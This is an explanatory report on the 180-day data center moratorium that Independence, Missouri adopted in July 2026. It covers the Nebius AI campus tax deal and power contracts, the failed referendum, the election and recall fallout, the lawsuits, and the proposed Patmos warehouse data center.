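# The 180-day data center moratorium in Independence, Missouri (July 2026)

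## Independence, its electric utility and its rules for data centers

On July 6, 2026, the city council of Independence, Missouri, voted to stop taking new applications for data centers and battery storage facilities for 180 days. Palmer (2026), in *‘A good start’*, reported that the vote was unanimous. According to the City of Independence's press release *City Council approves temporary moratorium*, the moratorium did not apply to projects already submitted. It therefore did not affect the Nebius campus, a very large AI data center on the city's eastern edge.

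### The city and its council

Independence has about 120,000 people and lies just east of Kansas City, in Jackson County. Its council consists of the mayor and six other voting members, who each represent a district or the city at large. KCUR, Kansas City's public radio station, reported in *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* that the council approved tax breaks for Nebius by five votes to two on March 2, 2026, with Rory Rowland, then mayor, and Brice Stewart, whose district contains the site, voting against. A city manager runs the daily administration. Lisa Reynolds was interim city manager in March, and Troy Anderson held the post by August.

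Independence also has a charter, which works as a local constitution and limits what residents can put to a public vote. Opponents of the Nebius tax breaks wanted a referendum on them, but a city spokesperson told KCUR (2026) that the charter did not permit one.

Residents could still replace the officials who had voted for the tax breaks. They removed two council members who had supported Nebius and later recalled another, according to a television report quoted in *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026), a post on the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City. The recalled member was John Perkins of the First District. Palmer (2026) reported in *Independence councilman faces September recall vote over data center support* that the council set the date of his recall election at the July 6 meeting where it adopted the moratorium. He was the first Independence council member to lose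 a recall, according to Taborda (2026) in *Independence's AI data center decision cost another council member his seat*.

Zoning changes also go through the planning commission, which holds a public hearing on any proposed change to the text of the zoning rules and sends the council a recommendation. Under the City of Independence's *Review and Approval Procedures*, a tie vote counts as a recommendation against. The council does not have to follow the recommendation and can adopt the change, amend it, reject it or send it back for more work. In July, commissioners voted 6–2 against recommending a first draft of new data center rules because they wanted more information, according to Govly's *Planning Commission 7/14/26* (2026), a summary by a company that tracks government meetings and contracts.

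Both disputed projects are in the Little Blue Valley, in the east of the city. Nebius, a company based in the Netherlands, has nearly 400 acres there, off Route 78 and Little Blue Parkway and close to the Little Blue River. Patmos wants to convert an existing building at 2500 South Little Blue Parkway, with computers on one side and space for tenants on the other. On October 19, the council postponed a decision on the Patmos project (Palmer, 2026, *Independence City Council postpones decision on 2nd data center project*). On November 16, it delayed the decision again, moving a vote on a lease for the project to December (Ledonne, 2026, *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision*).

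### Data centers, batteries and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. The Independence city code uses the term "data processing and hosting facility". Columbia, another Missouri city, has drafted a definition that describes a building, facility or premise for the "storage, management, processing and/or transmission of digital data", according to ABC 17 News. The industry calls the largest data centers hyperscale, and these usually draw hundreds of megawatts.

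A battery energy storage system, or BESS, is a set of large batteries that stores electricity for later use. Such a system can be small. Silverton Power proposed one of about 5 to 10 megawatts to Linn Valley, a small city in Kansas, and asked to lease about an acre near a substation for it, according to the city's *What we heard about data centers and battery storage*.

A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate at which a site uses or supplies electricity. Engineers measure amounts of energy in megawatt-hours, so a 10-megawatt battery that holds 40 megawatt-hours can run at full output for four hours.

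Nebius plans a campus that can use about 800 megawatts, which the city equated with the use of about 400,000 Independence homes, KCUR reported. That works out to an average of 2 kilowatts per home over day and night, so one megawatt is enough for about 500 homes. At full load, the campus would use as much power as three homes for every resident of the city.

### A city that sells electricity

Independence owns its electric utility, Independence Power & Light (IPL), as well as its water and sewer systems. A company that wants to build a data center there must satisfy the city council's zoning rules and then buy its electricity from the same city government. In much of the United States, a private company supplies the power and the city council decides only how the land is used.

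The city gave Nebius its tax breaks under Chapter 100, a Missouri arrangement in which a city takes legal title to a company's property, exempting it from tax, and the company makes agreed payments instead. Nebius is to pay about $651.5 million over 20 years, which the city will share with other local taxing bodies. Reynolds, the interim city manager, expected the city to receive a further $30 million a year from the campus's use of electricity, water and sewers. If that estimate held for the same 20 years, the total would be $600 million, almost as much as all the payments in place of taxes. Because the city must share those payments, the utility revenue may well matter more to its own budget.

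This gives the council more bargaining power than most, since it can negotiate with a developer over power as well as land. It also gives the council a reason to want the developer as a customer, so residents have some reason to doubt that the city will judge a data center strictly on whether it suits the neighborhood. If the utility builds or buys capacity for a data center that then uses less power than promised, residents, as IPL customers, could end up paying part of the cost unless the contract puts that risk on the company.

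By the summer, city staff were worried about the power supply. IPL told the council in June that it would need new capacity to support economic growth, according to Govly's *Study Session 6/22/26* (2026). In August, Anderson described the city's problem as "more utility-related" than a matter of land use and asked whether its utilities could keep supporting industrial growth, according to Ledonne's *Independence looks to add more regulations, guidelines for future data center development* (2026).

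### Use by right and special use permits

Independence's zoning rules are in the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), which is part of the city code. The ordinance divides the city into districts, and a table for each type of district lists the land uses allowed there. Under the City of Independence's *Base Zoning Districts*, as they stood before October 2026, an owner may proceed with a use by right without a separate council vote if the project meets the standard requirements. Some uses by right must also meet extra standards, which the city cannot waive. A special use needs a permit for the particular project. The code forbids any use that the table does not list.

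Suppose a company owns 20 acres of industrial land beside a row of houses and wants to build a 30-megawatt data center there. If data centers are a use by right in that district, the company meets with city staff and submits its plans, and the city checks them against its rules on parking, landscaping, signs, sidewalks and so on. Those rules also require the building to stand at least 25 feet from a residential lot, or farther if that lot has a larger setback of its own. If the plans comply, the company can build. The council doesn't vote on the project, even if the neighbors and every council member think a data center is wrong for the street.

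If the table instead lists data centers as a special use, the same company needs a permit for the same project, and the public gets a hearing. At least 15 days before the hearing, the company mails a notice to everyone who owns property within 185 feet and puts up a sign on the land, and the city publishes a notice in a local newspaper. The planning commission or the council can require a traffic or noise study, at the company's expense, before it acts. The council can then refuse the permit, grant it, or grant it with conditions that reduce the project's impact.

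The hearing also has limits. The 185-foot radius covers the row of houses and little else, although noise from cooling equipment may carry farther. Opponents also have to prepare early, because the council accepts new evidence only if nobody could reasonably have produced it in time for the planning commission's hearing. Still, officials who answer to voters have to decide whether this data center belongs on this site.

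Neighbors can also file a protest petition when a company seeks to rezone its land. If the owners of 30 percent of the land within 185 feet sign the petition, the rezoning needs approval from two-thirds of the whole council, or five of its seven members. The petition doesn't apply when a company builds by right on land that already has the correct zoning.

Before July 2026, Independence treated data centers as a use by right. On May 20, 2024, the council passed the City of Independence's *An Ordinance Amending the Unified Development Ordinance* (2024) on the planning commission's 5–0 recommendation. That ordinance concerned data centers in I-1, the lighter of the city's two main industrial districts. The code reserves I-1 mainly for service industries of low or moderate impact and places high-impact industry in I-2. The ordinance's table has a single row for data processing and hosting, under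 commercial uses, so a room of servers for local businesses and a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts would both fall under it.

According to Govly, Stewart proposed the moratorium at a study session on June 22, 2026, to give staff time to review this arrangement, including the option of making data centers a special use. Daniel Moorehead, who leads a residents' coalition called the Independence G.U.A.R.D. Alliance, also saw the zoning as the problem. "The same zoning that allowed for Nebius will allow for Patmos," he told Ledonne in August. The old classification probably also helps explain why the fight over Nebius focused so much on its tax breaks, which needed a council vote even though a use by right does not.

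The council changed the rules on October 5 (Palmer, 2026, *Amid moratorium, Independence passes new rules for data center, battery storage zoning*). Data centers with an electrical load above five megawatts now need the council's approval.

### Timeline, March to November 2026

- **March 2:** The council approves the Nebius tax breaks, 5–2.
- **April 7:** Independence holds its election for mayor and council.
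- **June 22:** Stewart proposes a 180-day moratorium at a study session.
- **July 6:** The council adopts the moratorium unanimously and sets a recall election for Perkins.
- **July 14:** The planning commission votes 6–2 against recommending the draft zoning rules.
- **August 17:** The council postpones its decision on the rules, Ledonne reported.
- **September 1:** First District voters recall Perkins, which leaves his seat vacant.
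- **October 5:** The council adopts new zoning rules, 6–0, according to the report that Tony's Kansas City quotes.
- **October 19:** The council postpones a decision on the Patmos project.
- **November 16:** The council postpones the vote on the Patmos lease into December.

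## The Nebius campus and the attempts to overturn its tax breaks

Nebius runs data centers and rents their computing power to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Shopify. On December 5, 2025, it bought 398 acres in the Little Blue Valley, according to the City of Independence's *Eastgate Development Update* (2025), a set of slides for the council. The seller was NorthPoint Development, which owns a business park of about 1,200 acres there. The city had rezoned the area for business parks and industry in 2022, so Nebius didn't need a zoning change, according to the City of Independence's *Nebius Data Center FAQs*.

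Nebius plans about 2.1 million square feet of buildings and expects to put them up over three to five years. The project will create 1,200 construction jobs and 130 permanent ones, according to Evertiq's *Dutch firm Nebius breaks ground on AI factory in Missouri* (2026). Crews were clearing the land in February, before the council voted on the tax breaks. Dawn Hahnfeld, who lives a couple hundred feet from the site, learned of the project when her husband spoke to the equipment operators, according to KCUR's *Independence may give tax breaks to a massive AI data center* (2026). Nebius formally broke ground in mid-May, as Ledonne reported in *Independence residents call for data center moratorium to pause hyperscale AI development*.

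Many residents worried about water. Nebius plans to cool its chips with a closed loop, in which a fixed volume of fluid circulates through sealed pipes, so little water evaporates. The City of Independence expects each 200-megawatt building to need about 1 million gallons to fill the system and about 200,000 more each year. Four such buildings and their staff would use roughly 4,000 gallons a day. The city's largest retail customer uses more than 160,000 gallons a day, and the city's treatment plant produces about 28 million. Water use therefore looks like one of the weaker objections to the campus, much less serious than electricity use.

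### Where the power comes from

The campus's planned 800 megawatts is about three times what Independence now generates, according to Ledonne's *Independence approves hyperscale AI data center, issues $150 billion in bonds*. Some reports give 1.2 gigawatts. A Nebius spokesperson told KCUR that the higher figure includes reserves, which are spare capacity for times when demand peaks or a generator fails. The city's figures are similar, with 800 megawatts for the campus and another 300 that the Southwest Power Pool, the regional grid operator, requires in reserve.

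Most of the power is to come from a natural gas plant on the site of the Blue Valley Power Plant, a coal-fired plant next to the campus that the city closed in 2020. A private company, Independence Power Partners, will lease about 91 acres there and build the new plant. The company is a joint venture between the oil and gas trader United Energy Trading and the energy manager Exigent Energy, according to MetroWire Media. The first phase has 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 225 megawatts, and the second would bring the total to about 800 megawatts. *Patmos Plans Data Center in Independence, Missouri, Amid Moratorium Debate* (Oladimeji, 2026) gave a target of 1.1 gigawatts by 2029, which matches the campus's load plus the required reserve. KCUR put the cost of the plan at $2 billion.

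IPL will buy the new plant's power from its owners under one long-term contract and sell it to Nebius under another. Until the plant is ready, IPL needs power from elsewhere. MetroWire Media reported that the city was negotiating four contracts with suppliers including NextEra Energy and Evergy, and would pass the cost on to Nebius.

This arrangement puts IPL between the plant's owners, whom it must pay, and one very large customer. The City of Independence listed several protections for other customers. Nebius pays the full cost of its electricity even if market prices change, and pays each month's bill in advance. It must also provide a financial guarantee in case it goes bankrupt or closes. The city takes on no debt for the plant and can renegotiate or cancel the second phase without penalty if transmission costs exceed projections.

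Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that scrutinizes business subsidies, told KCUR that if the data center failed, the plan would shift the financial risk to IPL and its customers. The city's slides give no figure for the guarantee. A guarantee that covered the rest of IPL's contract with the plant would protect residents if Nebius left early, but one that covered a few months of bills would not.

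The council settled the power supply before most residents had heard of the project. It reviewed the contracts in a closed session on November 17, 2025, and authorized them a week later. On December 1 it fully exempted the power plant from property tax, reasoning that IPL would have paid the tax through the price of power. The city signed the contracts on December 5, the day Nebius bought its land, and presented the project to the council publicly on December 8.

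### How the tax deal works

Nebius still wanted a tax break on the campus itself. The Chapter 100 deal that the council approved on March 2 works as follows:

1. Nebius transfers legal title to its land, buildings and equipment to the city.
2. The city issues bonds for up to $150.6 billion, the projected cost of the property. Nebius owns the bonds, so the city doesn't have to find that money or pay it back from its own funds.
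3. The city leases the property to Nebius. The rent covers the payments due on the bonds, so Nebius in effect pays itself.
4. Nebius pays no property tax on the campus and no sales tax on its construction.
5. Nebius makes payments in lieu of taxes, or PILOTs, to the school districts and other bodies that would have received the tax.
6. The abatement ends in December 2046. Nebius then pays ordinary tax, unless it obtains another abatement or leaves.

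About $144 billion of the $150.6 billion is for equipment that Nebius would buy over the 20 years, including new chips every five years, according to KCUR's *Independence to vote on $6 billion tax break* (2026), which used the city's cost-benefit analysis. The remaining $6.6 billion is for construction. The total therefore isn't the value of the campus at any one time.

According to the published totals, a complete campus would owe about $6.9 billion in tax over 20 years at ordinary rates. Nebius would pay $651.5 million, or 9.4 percent of that. The tax break covers the other $6.26 billion. The company would pay a flat 10 percent of the ordinary tax on equipment, a projected $640 million. It would pay 14 cents per square foot on buildings for the first 12 years, rising to $1.04 in year 20, for a total of $11.5 million.

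The "90 percent abatement" understates the tax break on land and buildings. If $640 million is a tenth of the ordinary tax on equipment, the full equipment tax is $6.4 billion. That leaves about $510 million in ordinary tax on land and buildings, of which Nebius would pay just over 2 percent.

Most of what Nebius does pay goes to schools:

| Recipient | Projected payments over 20 years | Share |
|---|---|---|
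| Independence School District | $463.4 million | 71% |
| Fort Osage School District | $62.7 million | 10% |
| Jackson County | $54.7 million | 8% |
| Mid-Continent Public Library | $30.7 million | 5% |
| Metropolitan Community College | $17.4 million | 3% |
| Mental health and disability services | $16.7 million | 3% |
| State of Missouri | $3.0 million | 0.5% |
| City of Independence | $2.8 million | 0.4% |

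David Martin, an attorney who advised the city, told the council that a complete campus would pay $32 million a year in lieu of taxes, and almost all of that would go to other public bodies. The $30 million a year that Reynolds expected is a separate sum, the 9.8 percent of utility revenue that goes to the city's general fund. Ledonne treated the two as one and described the payments in lieu of taxes as income for the general fund.

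Reynolds's estimate also depends on how much power Nebius uses. For 9.8 percent of revenue to reach $30 million, Nebius would have to spend about $306 million a year with the city's utilities. If it spent all of that on electricity and drew 800 megawatts day and night, it would be paying about $44 per megawatt-hour, which is plausible. If the campus ran at half its planned load, the general fund would receive only about half as much.

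The tax break is worth $6.26 billion. Ingram's (2026), a Kansas City business magazine, and Ledonne both gave it as $6.6 billion, almost certainly because of a mix-up with another figure. In December, the City of Independence had used $6.6 billion for "land acquisition and site improvements", which is a cost to Nebius, and Ingram's described its figure as tax breaks "for the acquisition of the project's site". A tax break of $6.6 billion plus payments of $651.5 million would also total $7.25 billion, more than the whole tax bill.

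All these projections assume that Nebius completes the campus, but the contract requires much less. Nebius must invest at least $11.9 billion in equipment by September 30, 2030, and $3.1 billion in real property a year later. If it falls short, its payments rise in proportion to the shortfall. Under the city's plan, Nebius would buy nearly $36 billion of equipment by the end of 2030. The company could buy a third of that without owing a penalty, but the schools would then receive far less than they expected.

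The contract also requires Nebius to pay the full ordinary tax if construction halts for 90 consecutive days or the data center closes for 180. Martin told the council that the threat of removing the tax break was the city's main leverage, because Nebius would already have invested in the site by then. That leverage would be strong against a financially healthy company that broke the rules on noise, for example, but much weaker against one that had run out of money.

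### The vote and the arguments

The March 2 meeting lasted more than five hours. Palmer reports in *Independence bets on hyperscale Nebius data center to bolster tax revenue* that 49 of the 67 speakers opposed the project. Rowland had told residents in February that he favored the project, but he voted against the deal, which passed 5–2.

Supporters mostly argued that Independence needed the money. The city once had some of the busiest shopping districts in Jackson County, but many stores have closed, and sales tax revenue has suffered. The city has cut bus routes and closed its waterpark. "I've seen it decaying," Paul Post, who has lived there for 46 years, told Palmer. Post sympathized with the people on Bly Road, next to the site, but thought the project was worth it for the benefits to the whole city.

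The board of the Independence School District, which would receive an average of $23 million a year, passed a resolution in favor, and the district's interim superintendent called the revenue transformative. Valerie Byrnes, president of the local chamber of commerce, said that Chapter 100 was a standard tool across Missouri and that the project wouldn't exist without it. Construction unions wanted the work. Ralph Oropeza, who leads the Greater Kansas City Building and Construction Trades Council, summed up their case as "jobs, careers" (Palmer, *'Once-in-a-lifetime' win*).

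Opponents replied that the city was giving up too much for the project. In an open letter, Good Jobs First argued that nobody had shown why Independence needed to give up nearly all the tax. It urged the council to offer a smaller or shorter abatement, tie more of it to performance and consider excluding some equipment. Jobs were also a weak argument for the tax break once construction ended, because it comes to about $48 million for each of the 130 permanent jobs.

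Residents also had reasons to distrust the forecasts. An earlier development around a Bass Pro Shops store, which the city had also supported with tax incentives, failed to deliver what its backers promised and left taxpayers owing millions. Nebius had offered apprenticeships, school programs and equipment for the police and fire departments, but its community benefits plan wasn't binding, and the contracts didn't guarantee local hiring. KCUR reported that Daniel Moorehead, who lives off Bly Road, warned the council about property values and imposing risks on residents "without enforceable protection".

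Some residents wanted a smaller abatement rather than no deal. Andy Collins suggested 75 percent, which would have raised about $1.7 billion from the same campus. Project Mica, a Google-backed data center in Kansas City, has a 75 percent abatement for 25 years. Martin replied that Nebius would pay about 3.5 percent more under its own deal than under one like Google's, because its abatement ends sooner. His comparison holds only if Nebius stays after 2046 and pays full tax for the next five years. During the first 20 years, a 75 percent abatement would bring in two and a half times as much as the Nebius deal.

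### Would the land have yielded only $55,000?

Supporters answered complaints about the lost $6.26 billion by arguing that without the incentives, there would be no campus to tax. According to the city's analysis, the land would yield less than $55,000 in tax over 20 years if it remained undeveloped. That figure is credible, since Martin said the property produced about $2,200 a year, or $44,000 over 20 years before any increase.

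The assumption behind it, that nobody would build anything on 398 acres of industrial land until 2046, is much less credible. NorthPoint had bought the land to develop it, and it lies beside a parkway that the city finished in 2013. NorthPoint also owns the nearby warehouse that Patmos wants to convert, so there was some demand for industrial buildings in the area. A few warehouses on the Nebius site would probably have brought in far more than $55,000 in taxes, although far less than a complete data center campus, and the city might have abated their taxes as well.

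Opponents' figure of $6.9 billion has the opposite problem, since it assumes Nebius would have built everything and paid full tax without the abatement. At a study session on February 23, Rowland asked whether the project could go ahead without it. Mark Coulter, a local attorney for Nebius, read a statement that it was unlikely to proceed "at the same level of investment, if at all", KCUR reported. Nebius had an incentive to say this, and it had already bought the land and signed a contract for power. But equipment made up over 95 percent of the planned spending, and Nebius hadn't yet bought most of it and could have put it in another city.

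The council had to judge how likely Nebius was to build without a tax break. With the deal, public bodies could expect about $1.25 billion over 20 years, made up of $651.5 million in payments in lieu of taxes and, by Reynolds's estimate, $600 million from utility bills. If Nebius built the same campus without a tax break, public bodies would receive about $7.5 billion. Refusing the deal would therefore have brought in more money on average if the chance that Nebius would build the whole campus anyway was more than about one in six. This leaves out the value of whatever else might have been built on the land, which would slightly strengthen the case for refusing.

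The answer changes if the council considered only the city's own budget. The city's share of the payments in lieu of taxes is so small that full taxation would bring it at most about $125 million over 20 years, even if that whole share comes from the buildings. Refusing the abatement would have put $600 million in utility revenue at risk, so the city would have needed to be more than 80 percent sure that Nebius would stay. The school districts stood to gain billions from a tougher bargain, but the council negotiated the deal. This may help explain why the council accepted such a large abatement, although the Independence School District also supported it.

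### The referendum petition

On March 3, the day after the vote, opponents filed notice that they wanted a referendum. Their leader was Rachel Gonzalez, who helped run the Facebook group Stop the AI Data Center in Independence. The city rejected the petition on March 5. Gonzalez, Kharma Magers and Misty Vaughn sued on March 9, as Palmer reported in *Residents file lawsuit against Independence after city rejects petition*. They asked a judge to order the city clerk, Susanne Holland, to certify the petition so they could formally collect signatures.

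The dispute centered on two parts of the city charter. One lets residents call a referendum by filing notice within 10 days of an ordinance's passage, after which they have 30 days to collect signatures. The other lists ordinances that take effect immediately, including "any ordinance relating to a specific contract". The city argued that voters can't hold a referendum on an ordinance that is already in effect. According to Palmer, in *Independence responds to residents' lawsuit over council-approved AI data center*, it also said that companies need certainty when they sign contracts with the city or buy its bonds.

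Gonzalez read the charter differently, arguing that it excluded emergency measures from referendums and that the council hadn't passed this ordinance as one, according to KCUR's *Independence says residents can't force a public vote* (2026). At a hearing on March 23, the residents' attorney, David Whipple, argued that the word "however" in the referendum section overrode the exceptions earlier in the charter, Palmer reported in *Independence judge promises ruling by end of week in residents' lawsuit*.

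Jackson County Circuit Judge Jennifer Phillips ruled for the city on March 25. According to Palmer's *Court rules in favor of Independence*, she held that the ordinance had taken effect immediately and that "the plain language of the City Charter" ruled out a referendum. Every Chapter 100 deal involves bonds and a contract with a particular company, so on this reading Independence voters could never overturn one by referendum.

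The ruling also means nobody knows how a referendum would have gone. The group had more than 2,000 signatures by then, according to KRPS's *Judge says Independence residents can't force vote on data center tax breaks*. Palmer said it needed 3,488, while KCUR reported about 3,700. The lower figure appears to be right, because the city had 69,755 registered voters in its February primary, according to the Jackson County Election Board's *Election Summary Report* (2026), and 5 percent of that is 3,488.

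Reports of the Facebook group's size differ much more widely. KCUR reported nearly 2,000 members in February and nearly 3,000 at the time of the council vote. Three weeks later, KRPS gave a figure of more than 100,000 in a republished KCUR story, and Taborda repeated it in September. A group can grow quickly when a dispute attracts national attention, but 100,000 exceeds the number of registered voters in Independence. If the figure is correct, many members must live elsewhere. Either way, signatures and votes are a better measure of local opposition.

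### The April election

Thirteen days after the ruling, voters chose a mayor and two at-large council members. Rowland was not on the ballot. Bridget McCandless, an at-large member who had voted for the tax breaks, ran for mayor. She had come first in the February primary with 43 percent, 17 points ahead of Kevin King, a former union leader who had never held office. On April 7 she lost to him by 60 percent to 39, according to the Jackson County Election Board's *Election Summary Report* (2026) for that election.

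Jared Fears, the other member on the ballot who had voted for the deal, also lost. He had led the at-large primary in February but came third in April, behind Cody Atkinson and Jackie Dorman, who won the two seats. The new mayor took office on April 20.

The timing suggests that the tax vote hurt both incumbents. Almost 13,000 people voted for mayor in April, up from about 8,000 in the primary. McCandless gained about 1,700 votes and King gained about 5,700. Some of King's new voters had supported the two candidates who dropped out after the primary, so not all of them were casting protest votes. But King told KSHB 41, in *Lingering anger in Independence over data center drives voter turnout, council turnover*, that he firmly believed the council's decision had played a role.

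However, the result was not a clear vote against the data center. Before the election, King had told Palmer that it was the kind of project the city needed, according to KSHB 41's *Independence voters elect Kevin King as city's next mayor*. Dorman was the only candidate who fully opposed the project, KCUR reported, while Atkinson called for accountability. Brice Stewart had finished last of four candidates for mayor in February, before he became one of the two members to vote against the tax deal.

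King thought the difference was how he had treated people. He told KCUR that he had come out in support of the project but had also met with residents and explained his reasoning. His explanation fits residents' most common complaint, that the council had moved too fast and hadn't listened. King now saw his job as holding Nebius to its contract, so opponents had removed two supporters of the deal without electing a mayor who wanted to stop the campus.

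### The recall of John Perkins

John Perkins had voted for the tax breaks too, but his term ran until 2028. In late April, McKenna Cobb, a First District resident, began a petition to recall him. Ledonne reported that her group had 30 days to collect 1,104 valid signatures and had 745 at the first count.

The charter allowed another 10 days. The group handed in 78 more pages, and the county election board verified at least 1,214 signatures, 110 more than necessary, according to Palmer in *Independence Councilman John Perkins to face recall vote after successful petition*. Construction unions and Atkinson opposed the recall, although Atkinson had won his seat with the support of data center opponents.

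On September 1, about 68 percent of voters chose to remove Perkins. The recall was believed to be the first of 25 such efforts over data centers nationwide to reach a ballot, according to KSHB 41 (2026). Taborda reported that about 1,650 people voted, so roughly 1,120 supported the recall, slightly fewer than had signed the petition. That was enough under the rules, but the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the city thought.

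The campus was not the only issue in the recall. In *What comes next after Independence voters recall Councilman John Perkins*, Cobb told Palmer that residents had complained to her about roads and bridges, and that the district needed the basics before the council served "big, billion-dollar entities". Perkins said he had no regrets. The recall vote cost the city an estimated $164,000. City manager Troy Anderson said he would recommend a primary on February 2, 2027, and a general election on April 6, so that other local governments would share the cost of the election to replace Perkins.

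By the end of September, three of the five members who had approved the tax breaks had lost their council seats, but the deal remained in force. Nebius was building under signed contracts, and a new council couldn't revoke the tax breaks without risking a lawsuit from the company.

### The Sunshine Law and the suit to stop construction

The remaining option for opponents was to go to court. Both the July moratorium and the zoning rules that the council adopted in October exempted Nebius. Neighbors of the site had formed the G.U.A.R.D. Alliance, which wanted any pause to cover construction already under way. At a town hall in the spring, they heard from Steve Jeffrey, a St. Louis attorney who represents opponents of data centers across Missouri. He suggested suing under the Missouri Sunshine Law, which requires public bodies to meet and vote in the open unless an exception applies. If residents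 could document enough violations, he said, a judge could void the city's approval of a project or a tax abatement, Ledonne reported.

The city had already defended its closed meetings. The law lets officials keep documents about a negotiated contract private until they sign it, and Independence was negotiating to buy power from the plant's owners while negotiating to sell it to Nebius. If either party had learned the price the other would pay or accept, the city could have lost money. The city cited this exception for the closed session of November 17. It signed the contracts on December 5 and described them publicly three days later, which is at least consistent with the law.

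The exception doesn't automatically cover everything officials might have discussed in private, such as whether they wanted the campus at all. But the tax breaks will be harder to attack on these grounds than the power contracts. The council held a public hearing on the tax deal on February 16, discussed it at an open study session on February 23 and voted in public on March 2. If a judge voided only the power contracts, the tax deal might survive, and the city could try to approve the contracts again in an open meeting. Opponents would gain a delay and perhaps a second chance to bargain, now with a different council.

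On August 13, the alliance announced that it had filed a lawsuit to halt construction, according to *Independence Guard Alliance files lawsuit to halt construction of Independence data center* (Weakley, 2026). The suit alleges violations of zoning law, the city charter and the Sunshine Law, and a failure to enforce city laws, according to a KSHB 41 report quoted in *More Deets On Independence Data Center Restraining Order Fight* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). The residents also asked for a temporary restraining order, which would briefly stop work on the site while the case continued. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. The court scheduled a hearing on both requests for October 22, according to *Hearing set for October 22 on temporary restraining order* (Peters, 2026).

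## The Patmos warehouse conversion

While residents were fighting the Nebius campus, a Kansas City company called Patmos was planning a second, much smaller data center about two miles away. Patmos sells cloud services and data center space "free from Big Tech censorship" and has four data centers in Kansas City, Dallas and Phoenix, Oladimeji reported in June. Nebius is the main tenant of Patmos' 25-megawatt site in the former Kansas City Star building. Nebius has no part in Patmos' Independence project, according to *A community conversation in Independence*, a web page where Patmos answers residents' questions.

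### The building

The single-story warehouse at 2500 South Little Blue Parkway covers about 287,000 square feet in the EastGate Commerce Center, the business park where Nebius bought its land. KCUR's *Independence makes deal for $1 billion industrial park* (2022) reported that the city and NorthPoint planned about 20 buildings when they agreed on the park that year, and that Rowland expected 5,000 new jobs. Patmos dates the warehouse to 2024, but a property listing, CommercialCafe's *EastGate Commerce Center- Building A2*, gives 2023.

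Most of the building has never found a tenant. NorthPoint's broker was offering 268,543 square feet, or 93 percent of the building, in 2024, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *EastGate Commerce Center* (2024). CommercialCafe still listed almost exactly the same space in May 2026. The listing may have stayed up while Patmos negotiated, but those talks began only in November 2025, after the space had been on the market for well over a year. The long vacancy strengthens Patmos' case for reusing the building. It also weakens the argument that warehouses would soon have filled the Nebius site if the council had refused that company a tax break.

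Two nonprofit tenants already use part of the building: the Community Services League and Fort Connect, a program for Fort Osage High School students. Patmos says it will keep both and give them more space. It calls the project a "Technology Campus" and says it isn't a traditional data center. The city's old zoning table didn't distinguish between the two, and having a classroom next door doesn't change how the server hall is used.

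By June, Patmos was under contract to buy the warehouse. The reported $107 million cost of the conversion is the construction estimate in the building permit applications, according to Data Center Map's *Patmos Independence*. The figure therefore probably excludes the price of the building and the computers. For the first phase, it works out to about $6 million per megawatt, compared with about $8 million for Nebius, which has to construct new buildings.

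### How much power it would need

Patmos plans to draw up to 17.5 megawatts at first. The building could later hold about 40 megawatts of computers, and cooling and other overhead would bring the total to about 52. The table below uses the city's conversion of roughly 500 homes per megawatt. It also uses an assumed figure for Independence's current generation of about 267 megawatts, a third of the planned Nebius load.

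| | Megawatts | Equivalent homes | Share of the city's current generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse's existing electrical service | 2.5 | 1,250 | 1% |
| Patmos, first phase | 17.5 | 8,750 | 7% |
| Patmos, full size | 52 | 26,000 | 20% |
| Nebius campus | 800 | 400,000 | 300% |

The building already has power, as Patmos says, but not enough. The existing service is 3,000 amps at 480 volts, which on a three-phase supply gives about 2.5 megawatts, a seventh of what the first phase needs. Patmos has promised to pay for the upgrades.

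IPL would also need electricity to send through the new cables and transformers. At the June study session, its representatives discussed renewing supply contracts and expanding power plants, according to Govly. The new Blue Valley plant offers little help because Nebius and its required reserve take up all the planned capacity. Patmos would need a reserve too. If the regional grid operator applied the same ratio as for Nebius, IPL would have to find about 24 megawatts for the first phase and 72 for the full project. Patmos says it has offered "additional support for capacity reserves" but gives no amount.

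Power looks like a bigger uncertainty in the project's schedule than permits, which Patmos calls the main one. The project still depends on getting enough power from the city or finding a way to generate it on site, according to Baxtel's *Patmos*, an industry directory entry. On-site generation would change the project a good deal for its neighbors, because Patmos has told them it will run generators only as a backup.

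### What IPL would earn

Patmos says the first phase could bring IPL about $1 million a month at full use. A constant load of 17.5 megawatts would use about 12,800 megawatt-hours in an average 730-hour month, so $1 million would equal about $78 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Patmos says it would pay IPL's full standard rates, so its estimate is right only if those rates average about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for large customers, including any charge for peak demand. That is well above the 4.4 cents implied by Reynolds's estimate for Nebius, which negotiated its own contract. A smaller customer like Patmos would normally pay more per unit, so the gap alone isn't suspicious.

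The $1 million is also IPL's revenue before the cost of buying or generating the power. If the extra power cost IPL $50 per megawatt-hour, about $360,000 a month would remain to cover its other costs. The general fund's 9.8 percent share of revenue would be about $1.2 million a year from the first phase, or 4 percent of what Reynolds expected from Nebius.

### Water

Patmos expects to use less than about 10,000 gallons of water a day at 17.5 megawatts, after an initial fill of about 160,000 gallons. Two of its three sets of cooling pipes are closed loops. The primary loop uses some evaporative cooling.

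The warehouse could therefore use more water than the Nebius campus, which should average about 4,000 gallons a day with more than 40 times the power. But Patmos' upper limit is only 6 percent of what the city's largest retail customer uses. Even if water use rose in proportion to power, the full project would need about 30,000 gallons a day, or about 0.1 percent of what the treatment plant produces.

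Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and removing 17.5 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would take about 165,000 gallons of water a day. Patmos' figure of 10,000 gallons a day would be enough to remove only about 6 percent of that heat, so the rest must leave through equipment that doesn't consume water, which is possible. If the figure is a yearly average, however, the system could use far more on a hot July afternoon, when other demand for water is also high, so a daily maximum would be more useful to the city.

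### Noise and generators

Patmos says its chillers will sit inside the building and be inaudible from outside. It also plans a screened equipment yard behind the warehouse, away from the parkway. Baxtel says that yard will hold cooling systems as well as the generators. Both accounts could be accurate if the chillers are inside and the fans that release their heat are outside, but the fans also make noise.

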